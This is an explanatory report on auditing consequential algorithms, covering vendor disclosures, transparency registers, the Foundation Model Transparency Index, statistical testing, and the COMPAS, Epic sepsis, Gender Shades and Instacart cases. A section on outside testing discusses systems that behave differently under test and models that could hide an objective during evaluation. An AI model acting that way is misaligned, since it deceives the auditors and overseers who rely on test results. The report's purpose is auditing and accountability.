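A buyer who hears "95% accurate" should therefore ask:

- What share of cases does the program catch, and what share of healthy patients does it wrongly flag?
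- How common was the condition among the test patients, and how common is it among ours?
- How many alerts a day should our staff expect, and how many of them will be correct?
- Which cut-off produced these figures, and can we change it?
- Where and when did the test patients receive treatment, and did the vendor also use their records for training?
- What are the figures by age, sex and ethnic group, and how many patients in each group had the condition?
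- Does the alert arrive before the staff would have noticed the problem anyway?
- Who ran the test, and did they use the version we are buying?

The vendor's answers can matter a lot. Outside researchers found that a sepsis model widely used in hospitals, sold by the records company Epic, performed far worse than Epic had reported.

### American health-software rules and the return to contracts

The United States requires some vendors to answer many of these questions, but the requirement is about to end. The rule applies to federally certified electronic health record software, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it covers tools that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification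 or recommendation. Developers do not have to include such tools, but those that do must give users information called "source attributes".

These 31 attributes became compulsory in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health technology, lists much of what they covered. Developers had to disclose what a hospital considering a tool such as a sepsis alert would want to know: who made and funded it, its purpose, the patients it suited, its risks, training data, validation and performance, and the plans for monitoring it.

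ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, then decided to drop the attributes as part of a wider deregulation. It first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes the attributes and the related duty to manage the tools' risks. According to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December.

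ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed dropping the attributes. Some replied that the intended readers were the hospital teams who buy and oversee software, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. This is a good answer to the point about clinicians, who don't choose the software, but figures on how often the buying teams used the attributes would strengthen it. ONC's argument about the Food and Drug Administration is weaker because many of these tools fall outside the agency's review of medical devices.

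Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update to the model. Unlike a general rule, a contract lets the buyer ask about its own patients, withhold payment until the answers arrive, and reserve the right to test the system or show the documents to an outside expert. But a rural clinic has much less leverage over a large vendor than a national hospital chain does, and usually only the parties to the contract get the information.

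### Public registers

When a public body buys an algorithm, citizens have an interest in the vendor's answers too. Some governments therefore publish registers of the algorithms they use.

In Britain, public bodies fill in a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to describe how and why they use a tool. The form became mandatory across central government in 2024, and 59 records had been published by May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By August 2026 a third-party collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, contained 136 records from 73 public bodies.

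The government promised to publish records for all its in-scope tools by the end of 2025, and says it did. According to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's website, the promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and excluded the public bodies associated with those departments. The government encourages councils and other local bodies to publish records, but does not require them to.

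The Dutch register is much larger. *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*, from the local-government news site Gemeente.nu, reported that it opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024, when most municipalities had still published nothing. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 entries in April 2026 and 513 affiliated organisations in June. One typical entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers for supervision, and states whether the tool is in use and what kind of impact assessment the inspectorate carried out.

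The Dutch total is about ten times the British one, but the totals are a poor measure of relative openness because the Dutch register includes many municipalities, and simple rule-based tools as well as machine learning. A total is also hard to judge without knowing how many algorithms should be in the register. The Dutch government gave a rare figure for this in a 2025 letter about its tax authority, which had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and dealt with 39. The benefits agency, whose wrongful fraud accusations against thousands of parents brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021, was not due to finish until 2026. Members of parliament complained about the slow progress, and the ministries promised that the government's high-risk AI systems would be in the register by the end of 2025.

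Both countries allow exemptions, and each public body writes its own entries. A register is most useful for finding out that a tool exists, so that a journalist or a refused applicant knows what to ask about.

Public-records law can reveal information that no agency volunteered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for documents about a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that human clinicians reversed more than half of its non-approvals, bringing the approval rate to 84%. The vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials, so buyers have good reason to ask how a vendor earns its money.

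### What AI companies disclose about their models

A vendor can pass on only what it knows. Many products now run on another company's foundation model, a large model trained for general use. If a CV screener sends applications to such a model, the screener's vendor may not know what data the model was trained on.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the foundation models they build. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. They ask companies to submit reports, gather public information about those that decline, and let companies respond before the scores are final. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies,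 which averaged 41 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta, Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Companies became less forthcoming in some respects. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. But the 17-point drop exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

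Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models and with what effects. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size. Most companies publish test results, but none adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the answers.

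The companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, especially about how they built their models. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the priority each company gives to transparency. Business customers who insist on documentation may well influence that priority, which would be encouraging for anyone negotiating a contract. However, the index counts disclosures, and a company can earn a point by disclosing a poor practice. IBM's score of 95 means that it discloses a lot about its model, and a buyer still has to read those disclosures to judge IBM's practices.

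### Why source code can reveal so little

A source code release can leave out a lot, even though it looks like the most generous disclosure a company could make. The social network X has published source code more than once, and its releases are examples of this.

In March 2023 the company, whose network was then called Twitter, published much of the code that chooses posts for users' timelines. The code gathered candidate posts, used a neural network to predict how a user would react to each one, and combined the predictions into a score. Accompanying notes listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and minus 369 for a report. Readers also found labels marking whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or the company's owner, Elon Musk. The company removed the labels and said it had used them only for measurement.

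So outsiders did learn something, but the company withheld the network's trained parameters, the data used to train it, and the code for advertising and some safety functions. The published formula multiplied each weight by a prediction that outsiders could not compute. They therefore could not work out why a particular post had appeared in someone's timeline, or whether the system as a whole favoured one political side. They also could not confirm that the company was running the code it had published.

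In January 2026, X released code for a newer system based on technology from its sister company's Grok model. The code as first published revealed less than the 2023 notes had. It included the structure of the scoring formula but not the numerical weights, so a reader could see that likes and reports both counted, but not how much.

The same would be true of a lender that published its software. Code for running a neural network differs little from one company to the next, and most of what determines an applicant's score is in the trained parameters. A buyer who can get only one thing would usually learn more from error rates by group than from the code.

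### When secrecy is justified

Vendors commonly give four reasons for withholding information: trade secrets, privacy, security and the risk that people will game the system. Similarly, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies leave out information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Each of these reasons can justify withholding particular items, but vendors often use them to withhold everything. A buyer should ask which item is sensitive, what harm its release would cause, and whether an assessor bound by confidentiality could see it.

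Trade secrecy is most convincing as a reason to withhold things a competitor could copy, such as the code, the trained parameters and perhaps the exact choice of inputs. It is a poor reason to withhold error rates or excluded uses, since nobody could rebuild the model from them. IBM's disclosures suggest that a company can reveal a great deal and stay in business, although a company with a more sought-after model may have more to lose. An expert who signs a confidentiality agreement can usually examine the secret parts and report only the conclusions. But that is not enough for a defendant facing prison because of a risk score, who needs to challenge the score itself and whose lawyer can do little with an expert's assurance that it is sound.

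The objection that disclosure lets people game an algorithm depends on whether they can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. A borrower who learns that missed payments lower a credit score and starts paying on time has become a better customer, but an applicant who learns that a CV screener rewards the word "leadership" can add it without becoming a better candidate. The objection is irrelevant to a sepsis alert, because patients have no reason to fake their test results, and strongest for fraud detection, where people could keep their claims just under a published threshold. Confidential disclosure to an assessor almost completely answers this objection, because the assessor doesn't need to tell applicants the rule. The assessor may also conclude that a screener is a poor measure of applicants if adding one word is enough to raise their scores.

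A vendor should invoke privacy to protect the people in the training data, not itself. Privacy justifies keeping individual records confidential even without names, because a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify a patient. It can also justify withholding a trained model, since large models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. It does not justify hiding where the records came from or how the model performs for each group, unless a group is so small that the figures would expose its members. An assessor can work with the records in a secure environment and take away only the totals, but first needs legal authority to see them.

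Security objections deserve the most weight when the information would immediately help an attacker, as a password or an unrepaired flaw would. Much of this information is sensitive only temporarily, so the vendor should say when it expects to fix the flaw and release the details. General descriptions of a system are rarely as dangerous. Cryptographers design their systems assuming that an attacker knows everything except the key, and a product that becomes unsafe when outsiders learn its basic design probably needs a better one. Giving an assessor copies of sensitive files also makes the assessor a target, so it is safer for the assessor to examine them on the vendor's machines.

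Confidential disclosure, even when it works, keeps information from the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that under voluntary commitments and recent laws, companies increasingly disclose information about AI models in private, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. The same concern applies to the laws that require reports from the companies building the most capable models. A vendor can reduce the problem by publishing who examined the system, when, which version they saw, what they concluded and what the vendor did not let them see.

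## Testing an algorithm from the outside

An assessor can check some of the claims in a vendor's documents without seeing any code, either by giving the system inputs and recording the outputs or by comparing its past outputs with what happened afterwards. Some of the best-known findings about consequential algorithms came from people who had no help from the vendor.

### Four methods and the access each needs

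The simplest method uses matched pairs. Fair-housing groups in the United States have long sent two similar people of different races to the same landlord to see whether they get the same answer, and an assessor can test software in much the same way. In the car-loan example, the assessor would submit two applications that differ only in the postcode. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, one pair with different scores proves that postcode matters for that applicant. Further pairs show how often it matters and by how much.

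The assessor must be able to submit invented cases. This is easy with a CV screener that accepts uploads from anyone, but difficult with a lender that checks identities. Applying under a made-up identity may count as fraud, so the lender or its vendor has to provide a test version. The assessor also has to decide what to vary. Comparing the scores of two CVs that differ only in the first name shows the effect of the name, but a screener that marks down career breaks would score both the same, even if it puts mothers at a disadvantage.

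With sampled queries, the assessor sends many inputs and looks for patterns in the outputs. The inputs may resemble ordinary use or deliberately include groups that ordinary use rarely covers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, mentions that the *Wall Street Journal* created 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and learn what the app would recommend. Sampling queries requires an account or a paid connection to the vendor's servers, and measuring errors also requires a set of cases with known right answers.

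An automated account has no real history of purchases or payments, so it is a poor test of a system whose output depends on one. Assessors can instead collect results from real users through screenshots, browser extensions or public records. They don't need the vendor's cooperation, but they need the users' consent or a law that makes the records public. Volunteers are rarely typical of all users, so their results are better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens.

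Validation on local data is mainly a method for deployers. A hospital, for example, can compare a tool's scores with what happened to its own patients, which requires the scores and the medical records but not the model. It can do this before staff rely on the tool by running it silently, with alerts hidden from everyone so they can't affect treatment.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 52% in another. An assessor who looks at only a few dozen decisions may miss that gap, or find one that is due to chance. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists, and to collect enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly:

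(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ (0.60 − 0.52)² ≈ 600

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps require many cases to detect. Detecting the gap between approval rates of 60% and 56% would take about 2,400 cases per group.

A gap can be statistically detectable and still pass a common legal test. In 1978, American agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 52 ÷ 60, or 0.87, which passes. With small numbers, a gap can fail the test even though chance could easily produce it. For example, if an employer selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75. An assessor should therefore report the rates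 and the number of cases along with the ratio, which New York City's hiring-audit law makes employers publish.

Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An assessor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one even if the system treats everyone alike. Assessors can address this by naming the main comparisons in advance, or by repeating the test on new cases before reporting an unexpected result.

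Rare failures require a different calculation. If a system passes 300 tests without failing, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this upper limit approximately, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at that rate, the CV screener would mishandle 60 applicants if each of its 300 employers received 2,000 applications.

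These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testing thirty thousand variations on one easy case would provide very little evidence of how the algorithm handles hard ones.

### COMPAS: one dataset and several verdicts

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes what is probably the most disputed outside test of an algorithm. The American news organisation used a public-records request to obtain the reoffending scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. It kept only the scores from before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had enough follow-up for 7,214 people, and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

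| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two kinds of error that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), argued that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), both sides were right, because they used measures that cannot both be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

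A tool that predicts reoffending can be equally accurate for two groups by some measures and still wrongly label a larger share of the people in one group who don't reoffend. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in the first and 400 in the second. In both groups, the tool labels 60% of the reoffenders as higher risk, and 60% of its higher-risk labels are correct. In the first group, it correctly labels 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 200 of the 500 other people, or 40%. In the second, it correctly labels 240 reoffenders and wrongly labels 160 of the 600 others, or 27%.

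That part of the dispute is about which error matters more, so more data would not settle it. A judge interpreting a score may care most about the last row of ProPublica's table. A defendant who would not have reoffended but stays in jail because of the score has good reason to care about the first row.

The data also contained mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year cut-off should have excluded, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The inflated rate affects the last row of the table but has little effect on the other two, because each of those covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not.

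ProPublica also made the stronger claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and later behaviour. Rudin, Wang and Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), after trying to reconstruct part of the secret formula from the scores.

Rudin and her colleagues tested Northpointe's description of COMPAS, in which the score falls in a straight line with age. If the description were right, the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, and a plot of those lowest scores should be a straight line. Their plot showed a curve instead. After subtracting the curve, they concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also found that a model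 using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

They acknowledge that their reconstruction is a hypothesis. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind the parts of the score that concern work, education and drug use, and only the vendor, equivant, could confirm the formula. Outsiders have also disagreed with equivant about how many inputs the formula has. Rudin and colleagues describe a score based on up to 137 questionnaire items, while equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

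*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods designed to isolate cause and effect, and found that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. More flexible methods can account for a nonlinear effect of age, but they cannot adjust for questionnaire answers missing from the data. The race finding remains unresolved ten years after ProPublica published it because outsiders have never had the formula.

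The defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) faced the same obstacle. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores among the reasons for refusing probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by supervision. On appeal, Loomis argued that nobody could challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about criminal history and argue that the score was wrong. Checking the answers would help a defendant whose file listed 12 arrests instead of two, but it would not show whether the formula gave arrests too much weight.

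The court required every report containing a score to warn judges that the vendor keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minorities too high, and that it needs regular adjustment as populations change. The warning about validation is the strangest, since the state could have validated the tool without the formula. New York had compared the scores with reoffending among its own offenders and found them satisfactory. Reviewers for California's prison service advised against the tool in 2007, but a 2010 study for the same service found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

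American courts still use such scores widely. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) cites reports that more than 60 jurisdictions use some risk tool before trial, and notes that there is little case law on these tools' constitutional limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024) found that COMPAS was generally a valid predictor of reoffending in Wisconsin, but that its risk levels may not correspond to sentence length, which suggests that judges often depart from the scores.

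### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is a cleaner example of testing by sampled queries, because the right answers were known. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. Existing test collections mostly showed lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

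The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Testing by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown smaller gaps, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which the original study had not tested. This is unusually good evidence that a public test can change products, although companies that know the test photographs can improve their results on them without improving as much on other photographs. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature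 that guessed people's gender.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had properly evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received timely antibiotics, so its alerts added little to what doctors had already noticed.

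Researchers often summarise such results with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had not falsified anything, but its method could count a prediction as correct when the staff already suspected sepsis. The researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores generated after the staff had acted.

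Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Three studies evaluate it. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the model silently in a Massachusetts hospital group and scored it against three definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran it silently, without retraining it, in three Boston-area hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

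| Test | AUC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Massachusetts group | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition | 11% at one cut-off, for the definition used in training |
| Version 2, Boston area | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better, and its results are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. They also report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

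An algorithm's measured accuracy can depend more on what is counted than on which hospital it is tested in. The usual method is to check whether each patient's highest score was high enough. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse receives a stream of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC for the same model and patients fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24. A buyer who receives an AUC from a vendor should ask whether it was calculated per patient or per alert.

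### What consumer organisations do

People who can't run such a study themselves may be able to rely on a consumer organisation. Consumer Reports, founded in the United States in 1936, combines product tests with large surveys and advocacy, according to its *Who We Are*. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which the federal government set up in 1964, buys products anonymously in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially prepared samples. BEUC, Europe's umbrella group for national consumer organisations, coordinates its members' complaints and campaigns.

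Some of these groups have extended their methods to software. In 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, had technicians record the data that ten popular phone apps sent, and found that it went to at least 135 other companies. The council then filed complaints, and Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner.

Pricing algorithms are harder to test than washing machines because prices can differ between customers and change within the hour. Testers therefore need many people checking prices at the same moment. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested Instacart, an American grocery-delivery service, this way. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes live tests with 437 shoppers in four cities. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in a presentation of the same title to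 a United Nations working group, add that there were five controlled experiments, all in September 2025. The volunteers put the same products from the same store into their online carts at the same time, took screenshots of the prices, and stopped before paying.

Almost three-quarters of the items tested on Instacart appeared at more than one price. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that a product could have up to five prices, with differences of 7 cents to $2.56. The same basket from a Seattle Safeway cost between $114.34 and $123.93, and only 8% of shoppers got the lowest total. Basket totals varied by an average of 7% across the tests, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*.

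The design established that shoppers saw different prices, since time, store and product were the same for everyone. It is weaker evidence of what the practice cost them. The researchers' estimate that a typical family could lose as much as $1,200 a year is an upper limit, and a family that sometimes got the lower prices would lose much less. Screenshots also can't show why one shopper saw a higher price than another. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports that Instacart confirmed running price tests with about ten retailers, but called them limited, short-term and randomised, and said that retailers control the base prices. KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%* reports that evidence of the motive came from an email exchange between Instacart and the retailer Costco, which Costco accidentally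 sent to Consumer Reports.

Consumer Reports (2025) petitioned the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart said on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings appeared, that it was ending the programme. No regulator had ordered it to. A shop that depends on customers' goodwill has a much stronger reason to respond to bad publicity than a vendor of reoffending scores, whose customers are courts and prisons.

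### Legal access for testers

Many websites' terms of service forbid the invented people needed for matched-pair tests and the automated accounts needed to sample queries. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum heard that auditors lacked access partly because of the risk of legal penalties for scraping (collecting data from websites automatically).

Researchers in the United States who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination asked a court whether doing so would be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the main federal anti-hacking law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the tester's accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers after they used a browser extension to collect political advertisements from volunteers.

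A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Software companies commonly offer one to people who look for security flaws. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies extend the idea to tests for bias and other harms by promising not to sue testers or suspend their accounts. These promises are useful, but a company that writes its own safe harbour also decides what counts as good faith, and its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. A deployer can get firmer protection for its own assessor by writing permission to test into the purchase contract.

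The EU has gone further for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires them to let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, use data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers can also request internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended. To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request if it approves. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

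Either route is open only to researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. The European Commission has enforced the law, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 does not cover banks, hospitals or most employers, so anyone testing the loan program or the CV screener still depends on permission, public records or volunteers.

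### What outside tests miss

Outside tests can establish that a system treats people differently, but usually not why. A postcode may lower a loan score because the vendor wrote a rule about it, because the model learned the pattern from old decisions, or because a database supplied the wrong income for that area. Each cause needs a different fix, and identifying the cause usually takes access to the code, data or records. A test result also applies only to the version tested, which the vendor may replace at any time.

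Systems that behave differently under test are a more serious problem, and one that predates modern AI. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed.

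Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, but they could not tell what caused it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval from its new models.

A vendor of decision-making software could do something similar by recognising an assessor's account or a batch of nearly identical applications. Even without any intent to deceive, a company that knows the test cases in advance may tune its product until it passes them, and a model trained on ordinary applications may handle artificial ones differently.

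Assessors can reduce the risk that a system behaves differently under test by testing without notice, using ordinary accounts and mixing test cases with real ones. The most useful check is to compare results under test with results in normal use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. A bank could compare the approval rates from a test with those in its own lending records, allowing for differences between the two sets of applicants. Without data from normal use, a larger test does not help, because even 30,000 perfect results would show only how the system behaves under test.

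## Inspecting the code, data and model

An assessor who can read a system's code, data and records has a much better chance of explaining a test result than one who can only submit inputs. But inspection can mean anything from reading a log file to copying an entire model, so a contract that grants "a right to inspect" needs to list what the assessor will get.

### The ladder of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that assessors should be able to do more than submit queries to a model. They distinguish three levels of access to the model and add a separate category for access to records about it, which an assessor can have with or without access to the model itself.

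| Access | What the assessor gets | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Outputs for chosen inputs | Does the score change when only the postcode does? How often does the system fail our test cases? |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close did the model come to a different answer? |
| Full weights and code (white-box) | Every learned number and internal value, and the means to run and retrain the model | Which inputs make it fail worst? Can further training bring back an ability that the vendor tried to remove? |
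| Surrounding records (outside-the-box) | Training data, design decisions, internal tests | Who is missing from the data? Did the vendor know about the fault? |

Casper and colleagues group source code with the records, but for ordinary software the code is what inspectors examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add interviews with staff, who can explain decisions that nobody wrote down.

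Full access mainly improves the search for failures. An assessor limited to queries must guess which inputs might cause them. An assessor with the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, and pursue the changes that worsen it most. The assessor can also test the model separately from the filters around it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), such safeguards can hide what a model is capable of, and limits on the number of queries can leave an evaluator with too few results for statistical analysis.

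Inspectors can find things in the records that almost no amount of querying would reveal. For example, Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched popular training datasets and found child-abuse material that the datasets' creators had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries. Anyone can query an AI system repeatedly, the answers reflect how it behaves in practice, and the vendor takes less risk than it would by handing over the model. On this view, an informative audit requires at least query access, and the open question is when an assessor needs more.

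Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that whether outside testing is enough depends on the claim being tested. They consider it sufficient for measuring bias or showing that a model has some capability, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. This division is sensible but slightly overstates what outside testing can establish. As the dispute over COMPAS showed, outsiders can measure a gap between two groups for ten years without agreeing on its cause.

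A buyer should also check what a vendor means by "grey-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, prompts and settings that a company holds when it deploys someone else's model. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to the model's internals. A vendor could therefore promise grey-box access and deliver only logs that the deployer already had.

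### New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA that several people had left on the same object. FST divided the probability of the laboratory's findings if a suspect had contributed DNA by their probability if the suspect had not. A ratio well above 1 was evidence that the suspect had contributed. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases from 2011 and, for more than five years, refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a court's confidentiality order. ProPublica reported that the state subcommittee that recommended the program in 2010 had not seen the code either.

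The refusals ended with a gun case. Police had found two guns in a flat where a man named Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed, and FST gave ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. In July 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the source code was relevant and ordered the laboratory to give it to the defence under a protective order, which restricts what the recipients may do with it.

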